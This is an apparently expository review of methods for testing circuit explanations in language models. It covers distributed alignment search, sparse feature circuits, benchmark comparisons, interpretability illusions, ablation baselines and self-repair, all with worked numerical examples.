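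Suppose the swap acts on two neurons, with a learned direction of (0.6, 0.8), a base activation of (5, 0) and a source activation of (0, 10). The base has a component of 3 along the direction, and the source has 8. Replacing the 3 with 8 changes the base activation to (8, 4). Both neurons now have values that neither input produced, which cannot happen when a researcher swaps neurons one by one.

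The resulting claim is that this subspace holds the carried 1. A low score on new inputs counts against that claim, but the model might still store the carried 1 in another layer or in a form that no set of directions captures.

### Circuits made of features

DAS can find only a variable that the researcher has thought of beforehand. Sparse autoencoders provide candidate directions without a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use them to write an activation x as

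x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x).

Each v is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features on most inputs. The term b is the same for every input. The error term ε(x) is the part the features don't capture, so this decomposition is also exact. The nodes of the circuit are individual features and error terms at particular token positions.

The researchers applied this to subject-verb agreement. After "The girls that the teacher sees", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Intervening on every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated each effect from gradients. They multiplied the change in a node's value between the singular and plural prompts by the sensitivity of the output to that node. The simplest version of this method covers all nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it underestimates some effects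 in early layers. To correct for this, they averaged the sensitivity at ten points between the two values. They then kept the nodes with the largest effects and set the others to their average values.

About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. With neurons as the units, it took around 1,500 and 50,000 to explain half. (The scores leave out the first third of each circuit, where parts tend to process specific words that the test sentences did not share with the training sentences.)

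The comparison with neurons gives the features an advantage, because each error node is an entire vector and can contain anything. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance fell severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less. If a circuit includes error nodes, the evidence supports the claim that its features matter together with something undescribed at those places, which is weaker than the claim that the features alone explain the behaviour.

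The circuits that people can read also explain much less. For sentences like the one about the girls, the researchers raised the threshold until few enough nodes remained to label by hand: 86 in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits scored 0.21 on a scale where 1 matches the full model, so they reproduce about a fifth of the behaviour. The researchers' account is based on these circuits, though it may still be right. It has two pathways, one from the subject's number straight to the verb form and another that first moves the number to the end of the clause.

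Changing the units can also change the account. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used the kind of learned features that appear in attribution graphs and found some differences from Hanna and colleagues' earlier account of how GPT-2 makes greater-than comparisons.

### What finer units cost

The number of candidates rises quickly as the units get smaller, and it is infinite for directions in activation space. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 connections from one head to a head in a later layer, or 28,512 if queries, keys and values count separately. In each layer, a path can skip attention or go through one of 12 heads, and can then skip the MLP or go through it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths through 12 layers, even without distinguishing between positions.

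A researcher can test every head with one run each. Testing every connection this way soon becomes too slow in larger models, and testing every direction is impossible, so researchers use gradient estimates or a learned search. Mueller and colleagues point out in their survey that a learned search adds parameters that were not part of the network, and that its random elements can affect the result. The researcher must also choose the layer, the position, the number of directions and the training data, and the written account probably won't mention any of these.

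Claims about smaller parts of the network are more precise. Heads almost always have several roles, according to the survey, so swapping a whole head disturbs all of them at once. Swapping a whole layer disturbs even more. Knowing that a layer contains the name is a reasonable start, but it explains little about how the model uses the name. On MIB's separate test of circuits, those built from connections also generally did better than those built from whole components, partly because including a component counts as including every connection out of it.

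### Which units score best?

MIB includes a direct comparison of units for holding a given variable. For each task, Mueller and colleagues wrote a high-level model, then measured how often swapping a candidate part of an activation changed the network's output as predicted. The candidates were the whole activation vector, a selection of neurons, a selection of principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), a selection of sparse autoencoder features, and a subspace found by DAS. These are the average scores across layers for Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent:

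| Unit | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | A city's continent | A city's country | The carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 | 75 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 68 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 64 | 50 | 38 |
| Selected principal components | 53 | 62 | 48 | 37 |
| Whole vector | 46 | 53 | 47 | 35 |

DAS did best on all four variables, unsurprisingly, since it was the only method that built directions for each variable. The others used the high-level model only to select from existing units. The whole vector's scores of about 50% on cities are also less impressive than they look. Half of the questions ask about a different attribute, and a good unit for "country" should leave those answers alone. Swapping everything about the city changes many of them, along with the answers that should change.

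Autoencoder features did no better than neurons on MIB, despite their large advantage in the agreement circuits. But Marks and colleagues counted how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour, while MIB tests whether some group of units isolates a variable the researcher specified. The autoencoder's dictionary may not contain a feature that cleanly matches that variable.

A coarse unit is sometimes enough. In Llama, swapping the whole vector in the best layer gave the predicted output 100% of the time for the answer letter itself in multiple-choice questions. Finer units helped with variables that share an activation. In GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the identity of the repeated name from its position in four heads that steer the model away from that name in sentences about Mary and John. With whole heads as units, the best arrangement assigned position to heads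 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and identity to head 8.10. The average squared error in the predicted logit difference was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. With subspaces of the heads' outputs as units, these errors fell to 2.20 and 2.08. Saying that a head carries the position is therefore a usable approximation, but a claim about part of the head fits better.

The carried one was the clearest failure. Gemma-2 2B scored at chance, and Llama showed only faint signs of the variable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry a one at all, or may store it in a form that these units cannot pick out. A low score could therefore mean either that the account is false or that the units are unsuitable.

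Later in 2025, an open competition based on MIB tested further options. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results for one of them, a method that intervenes on complete paths. It did very well for GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. For Qwen-2.5 on the same task, the gap between circuit and model was 0.57 (zero is best), not far below the 0.72 for a random circuit. Precise claims about paths are evidently possible in a small, familiar case, but the method may not find the right paths elsewhere.

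One team also extended DAS with non-linear functions, which can recover variables that do not lie along fixed directions. In Llama, the average score rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to about 84% for its continent. For the carried one, it was about the same, at 53% against 54%. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently expressive function could find almost any variable, even one the model lacks, and they want more controls to check that the variable is in the model and not in the function the researchers trained.

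## Can a flexible mapping make a false account pass?

A false account can pass if the researcher has enough freedom in matching it to the network. This freedom may come from how the researcher rewrites the network, or from a mapping that training adjusts until the account's predictions come true. The non-linear functions that raised some scores in Llama are mappings of this kind, but a linear mapping to a single direction can also mislead.

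In the simplest case, a false account can pass without any training. Causal scrubbing allows any rewritten graph that gives the same output as the network on every input, including a lookup table. For a network that adds two digits, a researcher could list its 100 answers and claim that the network looks them up. The rewritten graph has one step, which uses the whole input, so there is nothing to swap and the account scores 100%. If the network never makes a mistake and its loss is zero on every input, the researcher may also replace the network and its loss with the constant zero. An account in which no part of the network matters then scores 100% too.

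Causal scrubbing's developers concede that it allows such rewrites. They meant it to check whether a given account is faithful, not to guarantee that the account describes a mechanism. Readers can at least see the rewrite, because the new graph is part of the hypothesis, and they are unlikely to mistake a lookup table for an explanation. A learned mapping is harder to judge because it may consist of thousands of numbers.

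### Changing the output through an inactive direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction the network does not normally use.

Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, and later layers use only the second. The base prompt gives the activation (4, 0) and the source prompt gives (−4, 0). The first neuron's activation differs between the prompts, but the neuron is disconnected from the output. The second neuron could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on both prompts. The information that the network uses to distinguish the prompts bypasses this layer.

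| What comes from the source prompt | Resulting activation | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The first neuron | (−4, 0) | 0 |
| The second neuron | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (−4, 0) | 0 |
| The component along the diagonal | (0, −4) | −4 |

The diagonal is the direction (1, 1)/√2. The base has a component of 2.83 along it and the source has −2.83, so the swap moves the activation by 5.66 along the diagonal, which subtracts 4 from each neuron. The prompts' activations differ only in the disconnected neuron, but the swap also changes the dormant one, so it changes the output even though swapping the whole activation would not.

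Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to choose a name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes very little. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries the name's position, once in this MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8:

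| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers that switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

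A reduction of 100% would leave the model, on average, with no preference between the names. Swapping the direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the preference, but most of this effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the preference. The direction in the residual stream does not have this problem. MLP layers can have many disconnected directions. This one maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later.

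The test sentences had different names, places and templates from the training sentences, so overfitting does not explain the result. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. One objection concerns the test that removes the disconnected part, which they apply to a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third hidden value changes the output to 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two changes the hidden values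 to (3, 2, 1), so the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the genuine carrier of x and the diagonal as the illusion.

The third value corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this remaining direction gives an output of only 1.8, so the genuine carrier would count as an illusion by this test.

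The figure of 1.8 comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it to length one, which Makelov and colleagues' definition of the swap requires. After rescaling, the swap gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third value passes. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the gap larger, but here it closes the gap. The diagonal also passes, because only one direction in this network affects its single output, and removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves that direction. The test therefore does not distinguish the two candidates in the toy network, which supports the objection in a different way. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden values makes the two directions exchange roles.

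Another objection is that the effect in GPT-2 is too small to matter. The model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and the direction in the MLP switches only 4.2% of its answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the logit difference as a measure, because an intervention that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with an effect this large would change the answer. Both points seem fair. The direction does shift the model's preference, but a researcher who required a high interchange intervention accuracy would have rejected it anyway.

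Makelov and colleagues found stronger effects in GPT-2 XL, where swapping one direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction can fit the uninteresting account "output whatever the answer was on the source prompt" and probably would not work for other facts.

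The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about how to describe it. In the two-neuron example, one can also describe the activation by its components along the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both components are 2.83 for the base and −2.83 for the source. The second neuron depends only on the difference between them, which is always zero. On this description, both diagonals carry the information, but their effects on the second neuron cancel out until the swap breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the geometry of activations, which methods should be able to discover. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper, so the disagreement may have narrowed.

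Whether a successful swap supports a circuit account depends on what the researcher claims. The swap is good evidence that changing this direction changes the answer, but it is not enough to show that the model normally uses the direction, which is what most accounts claim. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction about refusals. If an intervention makes a model refuse a request, it shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

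### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

A single direction is a very restricted mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied mappings that must be reversible but can otherwise be as complicated as the researcher likes. Such a mapping translates a layer's activation into an equally long list of numbers, some of which stand for a variable of the high-level model. The researcher swaps those numbers and translates the list back into an activation.

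They prove that some such mapping makes any algorithm for the task fit the network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
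- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. The assumption that a model can produce every possible output can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

The account in which a network adds three numbers by first computing S = X + Y shows roughly why the theorem holds. Since every input has its own activation, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from its activation and put 1 + 2 = 3 in the slot for S. Swapping in the value of S from the input (4, 5, 6) changes the slot to 9. The mapping then only has to translate the new list into an activation that makes the network output 9 + 3 = 12, and by assumption there is one. The account passes even if the network never adds X and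 Y on their own, because the mapping does the addition. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists but not that training will find one, so the researchers also ran experiments. One used a small network that checks whether the items in each of two pairs match and then compares the results, like the shape-matching network of Geiger and colleagues. With linear mappings, the account's score fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work, which suggests that the intermediate results are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear mappings, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex mapping scored over 80% even on an untrained network, where an unused activation would score about 50%. However, an algorithm that copies the first item and computes everything else in a single step scored about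 50% with every mapping, which the researchers attribute to the mappings' limited capacity.

The other experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences like those about Mary and John. According to the account, the model determines whether the names reappear in the same order or in reverse, then chooses a name accordingly. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear mappings on an activation in the middle layer. In models with random weights, the account scored 100% at every size, although these models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer mapping the account scored close to 100% throughout training. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover these high scores in models that cannot do it.

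A high score on new sentences can be misleading. The mappings worked on test sentences they had not been trained on, but the names in those sentences had appeared in training. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the score was low. The mappings had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than a general way of reading the order from the activation.

### Many accounts of one small network

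In the cases so far, the mapping has performed computation that the account attributes to the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several accounts can fit the same network even when the mappings are simple. They trained very small networks to compute logical functions so that they could list the possible circuits and test them.

Their main example is exclusive or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output "true" if either holds. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ, so they are different accounts of how a network computes exclusive or.

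The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways:

They took every subset of the network's neurons and connections, deleted the rest, and checked whether the remainder still computed exclusive or. They found 85 circuits that did so without error. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate whose values agreed with the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

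One study tried to match the intermediate steps of two algorithms for exclusive or to groups of neurons. It counted only matches that correctly predicted the result of every interchange intervention, and it excluded any that merely restricted another match to a smaller range of activations. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 such matches.

The counts exclude trivial differences, such as relabelling true as false, and interpretations in the circuit search that spread one gate over several neurons. However, two accounts count as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and some of these could describe real duplicates within the network. The totals are therefore not the number of fundamentally different explanations. Still, two incompatible algorithms with perfect scores are enough to show that a perfect score does not single out one account.

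As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of accounts, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had fewer spare neurons.

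It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Exclusive or has only four distinct inputs before noise is added, so each gate has to agree with the network on very few cases. A language task has far more inputs on which a false account could fail, but there are also far more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could list the circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

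### Possible safeguards

Most researchers use linear mappings, which assume that networks store variables along fixed directions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, so a true account may fail under a linear mapping. A misleading account can also pass under one, as happened with the direction in GPT-2's MLP, which was linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise balancing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

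Nobody has found a principled way to make that trade-off. The same problem came up in an older debate about classifiers that read information from activations, and it was never resolved. Still, the simplest mapping that works may be informative. In the largest Pythia model, mappings with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and a linear mapping came close only in the fully trained model. This could mean that training made the variable easier to read. That interpretation assumes that a variable is easier to read if the network uses it, which is plausible but unproven.

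Testing on new inputs helps only if they differ from the old ones in whatever the mapping has memorised. In Pythia, new sentences with familiar names did not reveal the problem, but new names did. Even a demanding test of this kind has limits, since the direction in GPT-2's MLP worked with both new names and new templates.

One control is to train the same mapping on an untrained network. If the account scores as well there, the score is no evidence that the trained network implements it. This assumes that random weights do not already carry out the algorithm, which is reasonable for most accounts. The control would have shown that the Pythia score was not evidence for the account, and a test with random weights in GPT-2's MLP likewise showed that the direction did not depend on anything the layer had learned. Subtracting the control's score from the real one would be a mistake, because the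 difference can be negative, which would have no clear meaning. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it, perhaps because their activations had become harder for the mapping to use.

A researcher could choose the simplest account by keeping only the circuit with the fewest parts, which assumes that networks use no more parts than they need. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, this criterion did not narrow the candidates to one explanation. They also see no good reason to reject a quite different account because it has one extra node.

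Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which interventions their evidence covers and which hypotheses it cannot distinguish. This requires listing the alternative hypotheses. A computer can list many of them for a network that computes exclusive or, but nobody can do this for GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic position that accepts several accounts as long as each helps predict or control the network. That works for the inputs and interventions already tested. For others, incompatible accounts may predict different outputs, and a researcher who has reported only one account will not know where to look for these differences.

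A simpler version is feasible for large models. The researcher lists the few rival accounts a sceptical reader would suggest, then chooses swaps for which those accounts predict different outputs, like the swap from (4, 5, 9) in the network that adds three numbers.

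## What does "the rest does not matter" mean under each kind of ablation?

To test whether the parts that a circuit account leaves out really are unimportant, a researcher overwrites their activations and checks that the model still behaves normally. The account seldom specifies the ablation baseline, the value to write in, but each of the common baselines gives "the rest does not matter" a different meaning:

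| Ablation | Value written in | What it means if the model still behaves normally |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The model does not need anything from this part, even what the part contributes on every input |
| Mean | The part's average activation over a dataset | The model does not need this part to vary, and the average will do |
| Resample | The part's activation on a random input from the dataset | The model does not need this part to respond to the current input rather than another |
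| Matched counterfactual | The part's activation on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect | The model does not need what this part carries about that difference |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm | Some fixed value can replace this part on every input |

With a matched counterfactual, the claim also depends on the pair of prompts, since any part that works identically on both prompts appears unimportant. In the sentences about Mary and John, replacing "Mary" with "Alice" tests for parts that carry the names themselves, while replacing the second "John" with a third name tests for parts that detect a repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences like these when searching for a circuit, and prompts that vary everything the account mentions when confirming one.

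### A component that never affects the answer

Suppose a component's activation *a* is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, and the output includes the term (*a* − 2)². This term is 1 on every input, so the output does not depend on which of the two values the activation takes.

| Ablation | Value of *a* | Value of the term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 |
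| Resample | 1 or 3 | 1 |

A researcher who used zeros or means would see the output change and conclude that the component matters. Resampling, a matched counterfactual and optimal ablation would all leave the term at 1, so the output would not change. Optimal ablation would do this by choosing 1 or 3 as the constant.

### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing uses resample ablation for unimportant parts. Its developers object to zero and mean ablation partly because these can put a component in a state that no input produces. Later layers were never trained to respond to such a state, so the effect on performance may have little to do with the component's role. For example, a model that estimates house prices might give higher estimates when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then seem to hurt performance on houses that the model already overvalues and improve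 it on houses that it undervalues.

Replacing an activation with a constant also removes variation that the model may respond to. The developers imagine a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but if M2 is off, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If a researcher sets M2 to zero, the model switches to M3, and M2 appears to do nothing. If the researcher instead gives M2 its activation from another input, the model doesn't switch to M3 and performs much worse, which shows that it was relying on M2. The developers concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

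### The case for a fitted constant

One could also conclude from this example that the model can do the task without M2. Li and Janson (2024) study that question in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* by asking how well a model could do on a task if a component carried no information about the input.

They distinguish two ways that overwriting an activation does harm. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect they want to measure, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Resampling is prone to spoofing because it inserts information about a different input, which may contradict what the rest of the network has computed.

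To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the activation with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(Mₐ(X), M(X))].

M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, Mₐ(X) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and L measures how far apart the two are. The search for a* uses gradient descent, starting from the mean.

On average, the best constant does no more harm than any other replacement chosen without using the current input. Resampling, for instance, picks a constant at random each time, so its expected harm is the average of the harm done by those constants, which cannot be lower than the harm done by the best one. Suppose the output now includes *a* itself, still 1 or 3, and we measure harm as the average squared change in the output. Zero ablation scores 5, resampling scores 2, and the best constant, here the mean, scores 1. The extra harm from zeros and resampling is all spoofing,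 since the best constant carries no more information about the input than they do.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much harm as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Its ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from matched counterfactuals, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for means and resampling and 0.59 for zeros. Li and Janson consider matched counterfactuals the best of the older methods, but someone has to design the pairs for each task, and the two prompts in a pair are so similar that the replacement can still carry useful information about the original.

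Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of a given size under each method. With 1,000 connections, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than with means, and 88% lower than with resampling. They also compared their search results with the circuits researchers had found by hand for this task and for greater-than comparisons. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had losses only 29% and 42% lower than the manual circuits. Under the other methods, the search found circuits that were smaller than the manual ones and had losses 70% to 85% lower. Li and Janson infer that the older methods make good circuits look worse than they are.

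That is plausible, but a lower loss is not independent evidence for the method, because the constants were chosen to minimise it. The best constant may also be a value that no input produces, so the objection to unnatural states still applies. In the dropout example, the optimal constant for M2 could be zero, in which case M3 would take over and M2 would appear dispensable. That result is correct about what the model could do without, but misleading about how it normally works.

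### One circuit, scores from below 0% to above 100%

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices affect a circuit's score. They list six:

- the units that make up the circuit, such as heads or neurons
- whether to overwrite whole parts, connections or complete paths
- the ablation baseline
- whether to overwrite at every token position or only at some
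- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

The seven earlier studies they reviewed had all used different combinations.

Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits, starting with the one for Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported that this circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they overwrote whole heads outside it with averages and distinguished between token positions. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices, some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it prefers the wrong one. The original description specifies the circuit's connections and token positions, yet the test that matched both gave a median score well over 100%.

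| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overwrite connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from single sentences instead of averages | Lower, though for connections the difference could be chance |
| Overwrite at every token position, not only at those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Take the average over more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences in which the right name comes second | Higher |
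| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

The last change, whether to average before or after calculating the percentage, can alter the score. Suppose the logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1 in the full model and 3 and 2 in the circuit. Both averages are 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculated separately, the percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found some sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. They also point out that a circuit can match the model on average and still fail on many individual sentences, so they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

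The second circuit completes descriptions of a Python function's arguments, in a small model with only attention layers. When the researchers overwrote connections outside it, the circuit did much better with averages than with activations from other prompts. The third is the part of Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports a player is known for. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the replacements came from prompts about players of other sports. Random guessing would give 33%, and overwriting the whole model with averages gave roughly that. The replacements from other prompts therefore both removed information about the player and pushed the model towards a wrong sport. The original work was an attempt to find where recall happens, with no claim to have found the whole circuit, so the low score does not refute it.

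Even when the algorithm is known exactly, the right circuit can depend on the baseline. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit can leave this connection out under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy, but must include it under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that used or approximated resampling, but they compared the results with the circuit for zero ablation, and all three methods appeared to make mistakes. When compared with the circuit for resampling, versions of all three that work on connections were perfect.

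Miller and colleagues conclude that the task "cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They suggest zero ablation if an account of the sentences about Mary and John is meant to include how the model determines that the next word should be a name, and mean ablation if the account takes this for granted and explains only the choice between names. This advice is reasonable given what each method leaves in place, though zero ablation may still cause damage unrelated to the task.

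### When later parts compensate

The effect of an ablation also depends on how later parts of the network respond. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that contribute more when the main name-copying heads are removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind Chinchilla model, using prompts about facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they resampled one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

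McGrath and colleagues found that a model trained without dropout still compensated for missing parts. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested might teach a model to compensate, cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on general text. They start with a head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing later responds, removing the head should lower the logit by this amount. They define self-repair as the difference:

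self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of all seven models they tested, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They thought a single explanation was unlikely and described two mechanisms that contribute.

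Self-repair can occur because a later component erases less of a head's effect once the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1, and the other 0.7 is self-repair.

**Rescaling.** Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a helpful head usually makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation,

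change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss, without any change in the output of later heads or MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

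The ablation baseline also affects rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it helped most, S was larger than S′ for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation, and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the divisor fixed.

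Self-repair can hide a head with a large direct effect, but Rushing and Nanda are not too worried about its impact on circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even when self-repair offsets much of the effect of ablating them. Self-repair is more likely to cause mistakes about borderline components.

### Was the compensation already there?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model's apparent repair after an ablation comes from opposition already present in the normal model. A later part that partly counteracts a signal counteracts it less as the signal weakens. Erasure already works this way, and they propose the same explanation for backup heads, although the name suggests a head that switches on when another fails.

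They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. Let *m* be the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Overwriting the neuron with a value *v* then gives a dose of

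λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint between them. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. On the true statement, *m* is 5 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation gives a dose of −5. A researcher who meant to remove the signal would instead reverse it and make it five times as strong. On the false statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 5, which makes the signal five times as strong in its original direction.

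Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two of the main name-copying heads on sentences like those about Mary and John. Both medians were close to 0, but 40% of pairs had doses above 1 or below −1 for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Resampling gives a dose near 1 when the replacement comes from a statement with the same verdict, and near −1 when the verdict is opposite. This variation in dose could be one reason self-repair looks so noisy.

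Within the range from −1 to 1, they propose that a later part's contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

"Own" is what the part contributes at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly the part depends on the neuron. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the part contributes −0.3 in the normal model, 0.2 at the midpoint, and 0.7 after a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight. A backup that switches on would instead stay at −0.3 until the signal became weak enough, then rise.

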